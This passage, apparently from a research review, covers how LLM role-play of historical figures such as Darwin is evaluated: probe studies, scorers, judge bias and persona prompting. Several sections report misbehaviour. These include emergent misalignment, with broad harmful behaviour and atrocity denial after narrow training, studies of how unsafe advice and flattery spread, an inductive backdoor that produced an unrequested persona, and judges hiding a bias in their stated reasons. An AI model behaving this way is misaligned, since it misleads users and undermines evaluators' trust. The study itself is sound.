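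Two further tests measured behaviour. In the challenge test, the researchers inserted the claim into the conversation as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge then decided whether the model defended the claim. In the reasoning test, the model answered a question whose answer depends on the claim. For the aether, the question might be whether light could cross a space without aether.

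Llama 3.3 70B gave answers that fitted the character's identity every time with a system prompt, and 98.4% of the time after fine-tuning. So if the model fails to defend Darwin's beliefs, the reason can't simply be that it wasn't playing Darwin.

### Comparing three kinds of training

The table compares three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B. Character training, the longer procedure, starts from a written "constitution". Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow training, in this case on bad medical advice.

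| Training | Probe shift | Claims defended | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a persona's answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The three probe figures measure different things. The 0.05 is how far era beliefs moved towards "true", and the 0.124 is how much further they moved than the matched falsehoods. The 0.28 is the average movement for denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people behind them, not for era beliefs. Of the 13 groups of claims, these two moved most. The 56% covers all 13 groups, including ordinary factual errors.

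The 0.124 also comes from layer 30. On text formatted as a conversation, probes from around that layer can't tell true statements from false ones any better than chance. Probes at layer 56 can, and there the figure is 0.201 for character training and within 0.04 of zero for fine-tuning. The layer 56 figures support the conclusion that character training changes the model more than fine-tuning does. Emergent misalignment can't be ranked against them, because Sturgeon and colleagues tested it on different claims.

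The fine-tuned models usually backed down without leaving the role. Under challenge, one Darwin said that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty about the aether. Good acting may explain some of this, because the prompt describes Darwin as modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty. But the fine-tuned models defended 64.9% of the true claims that their characters accepted, compared with 14.2% of the era beliefs. Modesty should have affected both, so it can't explain the whole difference.

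Models with character training defended 62.3% of era beliefs but only 13.5% of the matched falsehoods. They also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. This might still be better acting rather than belief, since the training pushes the model towards replies that fit the character's worldview. The probes are meant to distinguish the two, but their results vary. At layer 56, the original model's probe gives a gap of 0.04 between era beliefs and matched falsehoods. A probe retrained on the trained model gives 0.201, and the original probe with a recalibrated scale gives 0.39. All three suggest a change in the same direction, but its size depends mostly on the method.

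Emergent misalignment raised the probe scores of atrocity denials even though the training was about medicine, while the scores of ordinary factual errors changed by only 0.01. Yet the model also defended ordinary errors at a high rate, so this behavior was much more general than the change in probe scores. However, it defended true statements only 35% of the time.

The amount of training does not explain the results either. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 7,049 of Ada Lovelace's answers, the same number of examples as in the medical training. That model defended 3.3% of its false claims, compared with 45.8% for the misaligned model.

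### Why era beliefs score as less false

With every method of imposing a persona, beliefs from the persona's era scored higher on the probe than matched falsehoods, relative to the model without a persona. On Llama, the gap in the probe's raw units was 0.86 with a system prompt, 0.46 with 32 biographical examples, 0.93 with fine-tuning and 0.56 with character training. It was positive for nearly every persona.

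This doesn't mean the model came to believe the aether was real. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the biographical examples lowered the scores of every kind of statement, including true ones, though scores for era beliefs fell the least. In the fine-tuned Llama, era beliefs averaged 0.43 on the rescaled measure, compared with 0.86 for true claims that the character also accepted.

One explanation is that the persona slightly changes what the model treats as true. Another is that the probes partly measure how plausible or expected a statement is. For example, a claim about the aether fits a conversation with a Victorian naturalist, while the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth would be strange there. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief.

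The published figures somewhat support the second explanation. If fine-tuning raised the score for era beliefs by 0.05, to 0.43, they must have scored about 0.38 without any persona. Matched falsehoods started at nearly the same level. Llama has surely learned that light doesn't need an aether, so a starting score well above 0 suggests that the probe gives some credit to any plausible falsehood.

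Sturgeon and colleagues checked whether the truth probe was just detecting what the persona would say. They trained another probe to separate era beliefs from matched falsehoods, which it did with 95.2% accuracy. The two probes' directions in the model's activations were almost exactly perpendicular. The truth probe therefore isn't measuring what Darwin would endorse, but it could still be measuring plausibility.

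The researchers also replaced each persona's biographical examples with other material. On Llama, facts about the right person produced a gap of 0.88, compared with 0.67 for facts about other historical people and 0.33 for encyclopedia-style facts, so most of the effect on Llama didn't require the right persona. However, these figures come from layer 30, and on Qwen only the right person's facts produced a positive gap.

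The probe scores are somewhat related to behaviour. Fine-tuned personas defended about 7% of era beliefs scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above. This could be because plausible claims are easier to defend. But the personas were also more likely to defend claims whose scores rose more during training, which plausibility alone explains less easily.

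### Personas that nobody asked for

Narrow training can also produce a historical persona by accident. According to Sturgeon and colleagues' summary of Betley and colleagues' *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, training a model on archaic bird names caused it to adopt the character of someone living in the 1800s, though nobody had told it to.

The persona selection model offers an explanation. Someone who uses archaic bird names is more likely to be a 19th-century naturalist than a modern assistant, so each training example is evidence for the older persona. Facts in a prompt can have a similar effect. When Sturgeon and colleagues prompted Llama with 32 facts about a person but not the name, it took on the right identity in 50.4% of replies. The rate was 80% to 100% for famous people and zero for some obscure ones.

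Developers would like to predict how far such a change will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and tested them on others, such as home repairs. They also trained models to flatter users. They found that the rate of the behaviour on the training subject ($p_{\text{in}}$) roughly predicts the rate on another subject ($p_{\text{out}}$):

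$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. In an invented example with $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the repair rate would rise to 50%.

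For each pair of subjects, the five models fell close to the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along that line, so unsafe advice spread less only if the model also learned less of it. Training only the last three layers made the line flatter. For unsafe advice spreading from medicine to home repairs, the slope $\beta$ was 0.37 when the researchers trained the last three layers and 0.63 when they trained the first three. Flattery spread almost completely to other subjects whichever layers they trained.

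The predictions were less accurate for a model that wasn't used to fit the line. The line typically explained 67% of the variation in such a model's results for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. Mukherjee and colleagues tested only these two behaviours, on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Nobody has yet measured whether a 19th-century persona learned from bird names would spread in the same way.

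## How answers are scored

How often a model appears to adopt a 19th-century persona depends heavily on who scores its replies. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) used an LLM judge to label each reply as ordinary or 19th-century. A human reader then checked 220 of the replies labelled 19th-century and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. Much of the rest contained archaic fragments but no consistent character. A stricter second reader checked 40 of the 220 replies and found a coherent persona in 27.5%, compared with the first reader's 47.5% on the same 40.

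### One reply, five scorers

In an invented example, an interviewer asks a model playing Darwin in 1882 why children resemble their parents. The model replies: "The laws of inheritance are for the most part unknown to me. I have supposed that every part of the body throws off minute gemmules, which collect in the reproductive organs. Yet I suspect that each parent passes on a set of coded instructions, from which the body of the child is built."

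Darwin did propose gemmules in 1868. The last sentence is the mistake, because biologists didn't begin to describe heredity as a code until the 20th century. Some scorers would miss it because it contains no modern scientific term.

| Scorer | What it checks | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice with abstention | Whether the model picks "I cannot answer that question" when asked about DNA | Pass |
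| Keyword matching | Whether words such as "gene" or "DNA" appear | Pass |
| Trained classifier | Whether the wording resembles text from the period | Probably pass |
| LLM judge with a rubric | Whether the reply breaks the written rules | Depends on the rules |
| Human historian | Whether Darwin could have said this | Probably fail |

In the multiple-choice test, the model cannot write the sentence about coded instructions. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) decided against multiple choice for *Chronologic*, a benchmark based on English texts from 1831 to 1930, because recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. They asked each model to choose between a low-scoring answer it had written and a real answer from the period. Reasoning models chose the real answer 71% to 84% of the time, so they could often recognise their own poor imitations.

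A keyword filter misses the slip because no list contains every way to express a modern idea. It can also reject a good reply, such as "I have never heard of DNA." Keywords work much better when the researcher chooses the secret. Zhang, for example, could measure net use just by searching for facts planted in the scenes.

Classifiers can detect differences that readers overlook. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues compare an 1888 textbook, which gives "the real cause" of blood flow, with a modern model's answer, which gives "the primary driver", a phrase that was rare before 1960. However, their date classifier is typically off by about 17 years on a single answer, and most of Darwin's reply sounds Victorian. Such classifiers also measure wording more than content. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on period text raised its date score from 65.8 to 98.9 out of 100 but lowered its score on fill-in-the-blank questions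 from 65.6 to 38.9.

An LLM judge's verdict depends heavily on its instructions. A judge told to reject only mentions of genes and DNA might pass the reply, but it would probably fail the reply if told to reject any account of heredity as information. Ahn and colleagues labelled 300 replies by hand and compared the labels with LLM judges' verdicts. Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were more accurate when the prompt included a note on what the character knew at that point in the story.

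A historian is the most likely to notice the idea itself, but two historians might disagree about it. One might accept that Darwin could have thought of the comparison, because Victorians sent coded telegrams.

### Scoring without a judge

El Boudouri and colleagues designed their benchmark, RPEval, so that no person or model has to judge the replies. The model picks a character's emotion from a list of 13, answers yes or no to a decision, or replies freely while a filter looks for forbidden words. The results are easy to reproduce, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points in average scores over six runs.

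RPEval still depends on human judgement through its volunteers' votes. Each scenario got about five votes, so at least four of the five voters had to agree for a yes/no question to meet the 70% threshold. Five people voting at random would agree that often 37.5% of the time, so some questions with no clear answer probably got through.

On the 241 scenarios that test forbidden knowledge, GPT-4o scored 5.8%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 59.8% and the small Llama 3.2 1B 48.1%. GPT-4o's score was so low that the researchers suspected an error in the benchmark, but when they read its replies, they found that it often did answer the question. Playing the monk of 1125, it called *Inception* a matter "far beyond our time" and then named Christopher Nolan as its director. Llama may have done better partly because it knows less. A filter for forbidden words can't distinguish a model that withholds a name from one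 that never learned it, and it would pass even an empty reply.

The published averages give the three parts of the test equal weight, although those 241 scenarios make up less than 3% of the total. Gemini averages 62.2% and GPT-4o 44.4%. If every scenario counts equally, the scores calculated from the published figures are about 67% for Gemini and 65% for GPT-4o.

### Exact checkers

In some tests, a program can check an answer directly against the rules. For Blocksworld, a plan validator carries out the plan step by step from the blocks' initial positions. It rejects the plan if a step breaks a rule, such as lifting a block that has another on top, or if the final arrangement doesn't match the goal. The validator accepts any plan that works, including one the researcher never thought of. AlienCode's interpreter and AlienLogic's proof checker are equally exact.

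A program can score answers only when the test has rules complete enough for the program to apply. Renamed planning problems, invented programming languages and the ARC-AGI-3 games have such rules. In DiscoverPhysics, a simulator can check a model's predictions but not its written explanation. No set of rules determines what Darwin would have said about heredity, so the test that asks this needs a less exact scorer.

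### Agreement and chance

Researchers usually test a scorer by measuring how often it agrees with people. Raw agreement can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two scorers each pass 95% of replies at random, they agree about 90% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

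For example, the experts who judged whether replies were plausible for 1914 in the 2025 study by Underwood and colleagues agreed 79.4% of the time. They accepted about 64.2% of the replies and rejected 35.8%. If two experts gave verdicts at random at those rates, both would accept a reply 41.2% of the time (0.642²) and both would reject it 12.8% of the time (0.358²). Chance agreement is therefore 0.540, and

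$$\kappa = \frac{0.794 - 0.540}{1 - 0.540} \approx 0.55$$

This matches the published value of 0.554 apart from rounding. The experts achieved only a little over half of the possible improvement on chance.

Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it can handle more than two scorers, missing scores, and scales on which some disagreements are larger than others. It therefore suits a panel such as AlienBench's three judges. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), human raters agreed 71.7% of the time on whether a model's reply displayed agency, but alpha was only 0.249.

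### Can a language model judge role-play?

In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell which character is speaking. They regard this as a minimum requirement for a judge. In most of the questions, the model reads two turns of dialogue from a novel or screenplay and picks the second speaker from four candidates. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 68.8%, and most models scored between 40% and 60%. Twenty volunteers averaged 90.8%.

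In one dialogue, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the other speaker replies, addressing him by name. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% chance of being that speaker and Ron 10%, because the tone seemed too measured for Ron.

The comparison with people probably overstates the problem. Zhou and colleagues kept only the dialogues that were difficult for another model, Qwen-max, which were about a quarter of the original pool. The volunteers answered a different set, drawn from dialogues that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. Zhou and colleagues consider this a harder test, but a dialogue that a language model gets wrong may be easy for a person. Also, the judge in most role-play tests already knows who is speaking. Reasoning models generally did better than others, while two models with extra training on role-play did worse than the models they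 were based on.

Studies suggest that model judges are reliable for some qualities and not for others. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores for role-play correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two people, whose scores correlated with each other at 0.88. But in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between model judges and people on single replies ranged from 0.60 for guardedness to 0.14 for deference.

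Scores seem to be less reliable when they depend on what a character should know. *LegalWorld* (2026) compared human and LLM scores for how well characters in a legal simulation stayed in role. The scores were within one point of each other 92.8% of the time for lawyers but only 56.7% for clients. The human raters tolerated clients who knew some law, while the LLM judge treated this as a violation of the role. The judge may have been right, because the raters were law students and may have overestimated what ordinary clients know.

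*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) describes agreement among people as the practical ceiling for an automated scorer on subjective questions. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), a panel of LLM judges seems to have exceeded that ceiling. On a measure similar to kappa, the panel's majority verdict agreed with the human majority at 0.724, while individual people agreed with one another at 0.560. But a majority vote cancels out some individual errors, so two majorities will usually agree more than two individuals. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the models were better judges of history. The sample also contained only 30 replies.

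*Chronologic* uses a more elaborate method for questions about what a particular kind of person might have written. An LLM judge compares the model's answer with several real and imitation answers, one pair at a time. A Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, then finds a strength $\theta$ for each answer such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

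The researchers set the final scale so that real answers from the period average 90 points. On the writing tasks, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and the chat version of talkie scored 32.9. To check the scale, six people compared pairs of answers to 90 questions, in a sample chosen to include many close calls. They agreed with the automatic ranking 68.9% of the time and with one another 66.7% of the time.

A judge can also apply a sensible rubric that doesn't reflect what users like. Zhu and colleagues checked how often a judge could tell which of two replies a volunteer had rated higher. With a general rubric for role-play quality, it was right 48.0% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. With a rubric based on that volunteer's earlier ratings, plus the volunteer's next message, it was right 61.3% of the time.

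### Length, order and a judge's own style

LLM judges tend to prefer longer replies, even when those replies are less accurate, and may favour a reply because of its position in a pair. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an earlier study that found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) notes that judges may also prefer text that resembles their own. Length bias could be especially harmful in tests of whether a model can play a character who lacks certain knowledge, because a model that correctly plays Darwin as unfamiliar with DNA has less to say than one that explains it.

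A judge's stated reasons may not reveal its bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges favoured answers labelled as being from 2025 but rarely mentioned the date in their explanations.

Researchers can detect position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025) counts the result as a tie if the verdict changes. To reduce self-preference, researchers can use a judge from a different company than the model being tested. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues used Claude models as judges, and say they would have to validate another judge before evaluating Anthropic's models.

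Using several judges also shows which differences to trust. In *MemRole* (2026), all three judges scored the 32-billion-parameter version of a role-playing model more than 11 points above its rival HER-RL. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.1 points below HER-RL with one judge, and 0.7 and 1.8 points above it with the other two.

If researchers know how often a judge makes mistakes, they can correct its scores, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. Let $q_1$ be the share of good replies that the judge passes and $q_0$ the share of bad replies that it fails. If it passes a share $\hat{p}$ of all replies, the estimated share of good ones is

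$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

For example, a judge that passes 90% of good replies and fails 70% of bad ones might pass 60% of a model's replies. The corrected share of good replies is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%. The correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same on the new replies, which is doubtful when a judge is much better at scoring lawyers than clients.

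### When the judge knows the future

A language model trained on modern biology may score a role-play of Darwin by modern standards, even when instructed not to. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *Judging Against the Reference* by giving judges false reference answers to ordinary quiz questions and asking whether a reply agreed with the reference. On science questions with randomly chosen false answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what guessing would achieve. It often rejected replies that matched the reference because the reference contradicted what it had learned in training.

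Darwin's gemmules are more plausible than a random answer, but GPT-4o still fell to 77.1% when the false answers were plausible. If the reference says that Darwin would mention gemmules, a judge like GPT-4o might fail him for mentioning them and pass him for mentioning the coded instructions.

Newer models may largely avoid this error. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% with random false answers, and reasoning raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 49.3% to 85.2%. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that the problem may be worse in stronger models, because GPT-5.2 had the steepest drop when a text contradicted its knowledge. But that drop seems to come from questions GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory, so GPT-5's results are more direct evidence about grading.

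Hindsight can bias even a judge that follows its instructions, like the one in *Frontier Autolab* that knew which technology had won. Human historians also know what happened next. Before anyone sees the replies, someone can limit this bias by listing what the character could know. The judge then checks the replies only against that list.

### Controls for leak rates

A low leak rate may only mean that the character says very little. A model playing Darwin that leaks modern knowledge in 3% of replies but answers 95% of questions about his work is better than one that never leaks but claims to know nothing about pigeons or natural selection. A measure such as permitted use should therefore accompany every leak rate.

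Researchers also need to correct for guessing, as Zhang does with twin scenes. If an interviewer presses Darwin to say whether the molecule of heredity has two strands or three, a model playing him with no knowledge of DNA would still answer "two" about half the time.

### Best, mean or worst run

Because a model's replies vary, its score also depends on which runs the researcher reports. If a model has probability $p$ of success on each independent attempt, then over $k$ attempts

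$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{all succeed}) = p^k$$

If the model succeeds on each attempt with probability $p = 0.4$, its mean success rate is 40%. Over three independent attempts, it has a 78.4% chance of succeeding at least once and a 6.4% chance of succeeding every time.

*ExplorationBench* reports both Best@3 and Mean@3 scores. The best score suggests what a model can do, and the mean suggests what to expect from one attempt. The best score rises with the number of attempts, so comparing two models by it is fair only if both had the same number. When scores are noisy, a lucky run can also raise the best score. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* has a similar problem because it scores each judge with two methods and reports the higher result.

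The worst run matters when a single failure spoils everything, as when a character in a mystery game reveals the murderer. A character with a 5% chance of leaking the secret in each reply has a 92% chance of leaking it at least once in 50 independent replies.

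## What the results do and do not show about capability

If a model playing Darwin explains DNA, it has failed the test, but it may still be able to play a man who has never heard of DNA. A pass can also mislead, so a researcher has to rule out other explanations for a score before using it to judge what the model can do.

How much a failure shows depends on how often a capable model would also fail. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

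$$\frac{P(\text{cannot} \mid \text{fail})}{P(\text{can} \mid \text{fail})} = \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{cannot})}{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{can})} \times \frac{P(\text{cannot})}{P(\text{can})}$$

A failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability when the prompt doesn't make clear that the model should use it. In an invented example, a model that can't hold back modern knowledge fails 95% of the time, and a model that can hold it back fails 50% of the time because the prompt is unclear. One failure multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by only 1.9. If a clearer prompt cuts the capable model's failure rate to 5%, the same failure multiplies the odds by 19.

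A high score is strong evidence of an ability only if a model without that ability would rarely score as high.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a personality trait directly and have to infer it from answers to questions.

Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences up to 2024 for *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

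Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing any skills that a task requires but isn't meant to measure. If a benchmark requires background knowledge, researchers should test that knowledge first and adjust the scores. If it requires a strict format, they should let the model retry. For example, a test of whether a model can play a Roman senator should include a check that the model knows what senators did.

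A valid test should also correlate with other tests of the same ability, and not with tests of different ones. This is hard to establish for language models because larger models do better at almost everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) shows that standard statistical methods for extracting capabilities from many benchmark scores often measure little more than model size. Kearns instead assumes that size is one of the things that influence capabilities, and that capabilities influence scores, with some measurement error.

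Scores on two role-play tests can correlate even if the tests measure different skills. The correlation between scores on real and altered scientific laws, for example, might arise partly because some models are stronger overall.

### What a low score can mean

A low score may show only what a model does by default, rather than what it can do. GPT-6 Luna's aliens were ordinary until the prompt asked for strangeness, and then they became very strange. A control for this is to ask for the behaviour directly, but the request shouldn't reveal the scoring rule, because the model can then pass just by following it.

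The format can also cause a failure. In one case, a new layout for the same scene made Gemma-4-31B leak speech its character couldn't hear. Researchers can check for this by changing the layout and wording while keeping the facts the same. To find out whether the model misread the instructions, they can ask it in a separate conversation what the character can hear or which rules apply.

If a model answers a question wrongly in character but correctly without the persona, it may have been faithfully portraying the character's ignorance, or playing the role may have made it less accurate. Questions the character could certainly answer help to separate these explanations. Darwin spent eight years studying barnacles, so a model that makes a basic mistake about barnacles while playing him can't be portraying him faithfully.

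If the model also gets the answer wrong without the persona, it may simply not know enough about the period.

### Testing historical knowledge directly

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of knowledge with questions drawn from Seshat, a databank on more than 600 past societies. Each question names a society and a period and asks about one feature, such as writing. The model chooses among "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent". The inferred answers are for cases where direct evidence is sparse but indirect evidence suggests that the feature was present or absent.

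"Present" is the right answer to 47% of the questions, so a model that always chose it would look better than it is. Hauser and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each of the four answers:

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of questions whose right answer is $k$, and $c_k$ is how many of those the model got right. A model that always chose "present" would score 25%, the same as guessing.

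GPT-4-Turbo did best of the seven models, with 46.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B did worst, with 33.6%. When the researchers counted only "present" and "absent", scores ranged from 57.6% to 63.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The models therefore seem to have trouble with more than telling evidence from inference.

The choice of measure affects the ranking. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page lists raw accuracy, which puts Llama-3.1-70B (53.2%) just ahead of GPT-4-Turbo (53.0%). GPT-3.5 scored 44.4%, lower than it would have scored by answering "present" every time.

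Models did better on earlier periods. GPT-4-Turbo scored 55.3% on societies from 8000 to 6000 BCE and 38.7% on those after 1500 CE. A general idea of life in the Stone Age may be enough to answer many of the questions about the earliest societies, such as whether they had writing.

Hauser and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of experts, but no historians took the test. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), a benchmark paper based on Polish school-leaving exams, criticises HiST-LLM for this. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) compares models with about 20 history professors and PhD students on tasks based on the Chinese imperial examinations. The best models were competitive on historical reasoning and essay writing. They were far behind on explaining terms and recalling facts, but only compared with historians who could consult reference works, which probably explains some of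 the gap.

Newer models may know much more than those of 2024. The Complexity Science Hub, where several of the benchmark's creators work, announced plans to test models such as OpenAI's o3 in *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?*. However, the Stanford page still lists only the original seven models. According to the June 2026 survey *Reasoning4Sciences*, researchers had not yet systematically tested reasoning models on historical tasks.

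*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compares five history benchmarks. Scores fell sharply when the questions were unlikely to be in the training data, covered the whole world instead of the West, or required open answers instead of multiple choice. Hutchinson concludes that the best models still cannot reason historically. This seems too strong, because the benchmarks differ in several ways at once, and models reasoned about as well as historians in the imperial examination tasks.

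HiST-LLM also includes some role-play. Its prompt told the models to act as history experts, which was meant to improve their answers but may have made them worse.

### Does an expert persona make a model more accurate?

An early study, *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski and colleagues, 2023), found that personas could raise or lower performance. In one task, the model repeatedly chose between options with unknown payouts, so it had to balance trying new options against returning to good ones. When models played children of different ages, their exploration changed with age much as it does in people. On reasoning questions, models playing an expert in the relevant field did better than those playing an expert in another field.

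That last comparison doesn't show that expert personas help, because the wrong persona may have made the model worse. Researchers also need to test the model with no persona.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) compared accuracy with and without expert personas in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36. With a mathematics expert persona, it began by adding 3 and 6 to get nine outcomes.

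Personas did help with other tasks. A "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on a test of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%, and expert personas improved ratings for writing and information extraction. In models trained on another model's reasoning, even irrelevant personas improved reasoning, coding and science answers. Hu and colleagues think the longer prompt caused this gain. To attribute a gain to a persona's expertise, a researcher would therefore also need to test an unrelated persona of the same length.

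The losses on MMLU may not apply to the best current models, because the models tested included Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are much weaker. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They took real requests in which a user had given the model a role, and made a second version of each without the role. In one pair, the model writes an emergency guideline for heart failure, either as a cardiologist or with no role. Both versions forbid commas and specify how the text must begin.

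An LLM judge rated the content as more expert with a persona for seven of the eight models, by 1 to 20 percentage points. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose depth barely changed and whose claims became less accurate by 4.6 points. All eight models scored 17 to 30 points lower on following exact instructions. Ji and colleagues also warn that personas lead models to invent specific details, but the evidence for this is weak. The average score for avoiding unsupported details rose slightly in two models and did not fall by as much as 2.5 points in any.

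*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes earlier findings on persona prompting as mixed. These findings are easier to reconcile if a persona mainly changes the kind of answer a model writes. An expert persona can lead to a fuller medical guideline without adding any medical knowledge, and the model may then break a rule about commas.

In role-play tests, a loss of exactness matters as much as a loss of knowledge. A model playing Darwin may understand his beliefs but lose points because it writes a paragraph where the scorer expects a single letter. A researcher can check for this by asking the model, while it plays the same persona, an easy question that requires the same answer format.

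### Playing a weaker mind

A researcher might also want a model to make mistakes it wouldn't normally make. Teachers, for example, can practise on simulated pupils, but only if the pupils have realistic difficulties.

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 on reading comprehension questions. The prompt told the model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would and said that the pupil might not always be right. In the half of the classes used for the comparison, pupils answered 68.7% of questions correctly. The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%.

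The researchers also compared the distributions of individual scores using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (lower means more alike). It was 0.006 between the two halves of the real classes, 0.518 between pupils and random guessing, and 0.634 to 0.773 between pupils and the models. Scores from random guessing were thus closer to the pupils' scores than any model's were. Part of the mismatch comes from prompting the models to simulate a typical pupil, which doesn't call for variation from one simulated pupil to the next, but this can't explain the models' high average.

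Stronger models fitted the child roles less well. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.5%, compared with 97.2% for the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and a higher score means a worse fit. If a researcher read these scores as a measure of how well models play children, Gemini 3.7 Flash would seem less capable than Flash-Lite, although it is the more capable model.

Balog and Bakken then limited the model's memory by having it read the text, store a fixed number of facts, and answer using only those. This brought the simulated scores closer to the real ones, but it doesn't show that the model had learned to act like a weaker reader, because it no longer had the whole text when it answered. The method resembles removing speech the character didn't hear from a game character's prompt instead of asking the model to ignore it.

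Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils with specific misconceptions. In an invented example, a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, so 52 − 17 becomes 45 instead of 35. The model playing the pupil has to keep making this mistake while a teacher asks about it. It can fail by subtracting correctly or by noticing the error too soon.

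The researchers selected 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils that each contained at least one departure from the pupil's profile. In a third-grade subtraction task, 66.9% of the departures showed knowledge or methods the pupil shouldn't have, and 12.4% showed too much awareness of its own thinking. The figures for first-grade addition were 36.5% and 7.7%, so fewer than half the departures there came from knowing too much. Because of how the conversations were selected, these figures don't show how often simulated pupils depart from their profiles.

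Xu and colleagues then recreated moments when GPT-5.3-chat had shown more knowledge than its profile allowed. When they asked only the teacher's last question, the model did so again in 61.7% of the subtraction cases. When they also included the earlier conversation in the system prompt, the rate rose to 90.0%. In a science task, it rose from 21.6% to 47.1%.

Some of this difference probably arises because the researchers chose conversations in which this model had already failed. Restoring those conversations also restored the conditions of the failure. However, most of the other models also did worse with the conversation than with a single question.

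More capable models generally broke the profile less often, which seems to contradict the reading study. The difference may come from the prompts. Xu and colleagues told the model exactly what the pupil knew and misunderstood, so a stronger model could follow the description better. Balog and Bakken gave only an age and a general warning about mistakes, so a stronger model had more knowledge to hold back and little guidance on what to hold back.

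Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort did slightly better on single questions but worse in conversations. Small differences may not mean much, because the LLM judges' majority verdict matched human judgment only 81% of the time.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) proposes having a second model estimate how likely a person with the given background is to know each fact. The system would then let the simulated person use the fact with that probability. This could produce simulated pupils who vary in what they know, but only if the estimates are accurate.

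### What a high score can mean

A model may do well because it recognises a disguised problem, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with some renamed planning domains. Researchers can control for this by counting only the problems the model didn't recognise. If it recognised them all, they can change a rule so that the remembered solution no longer works.

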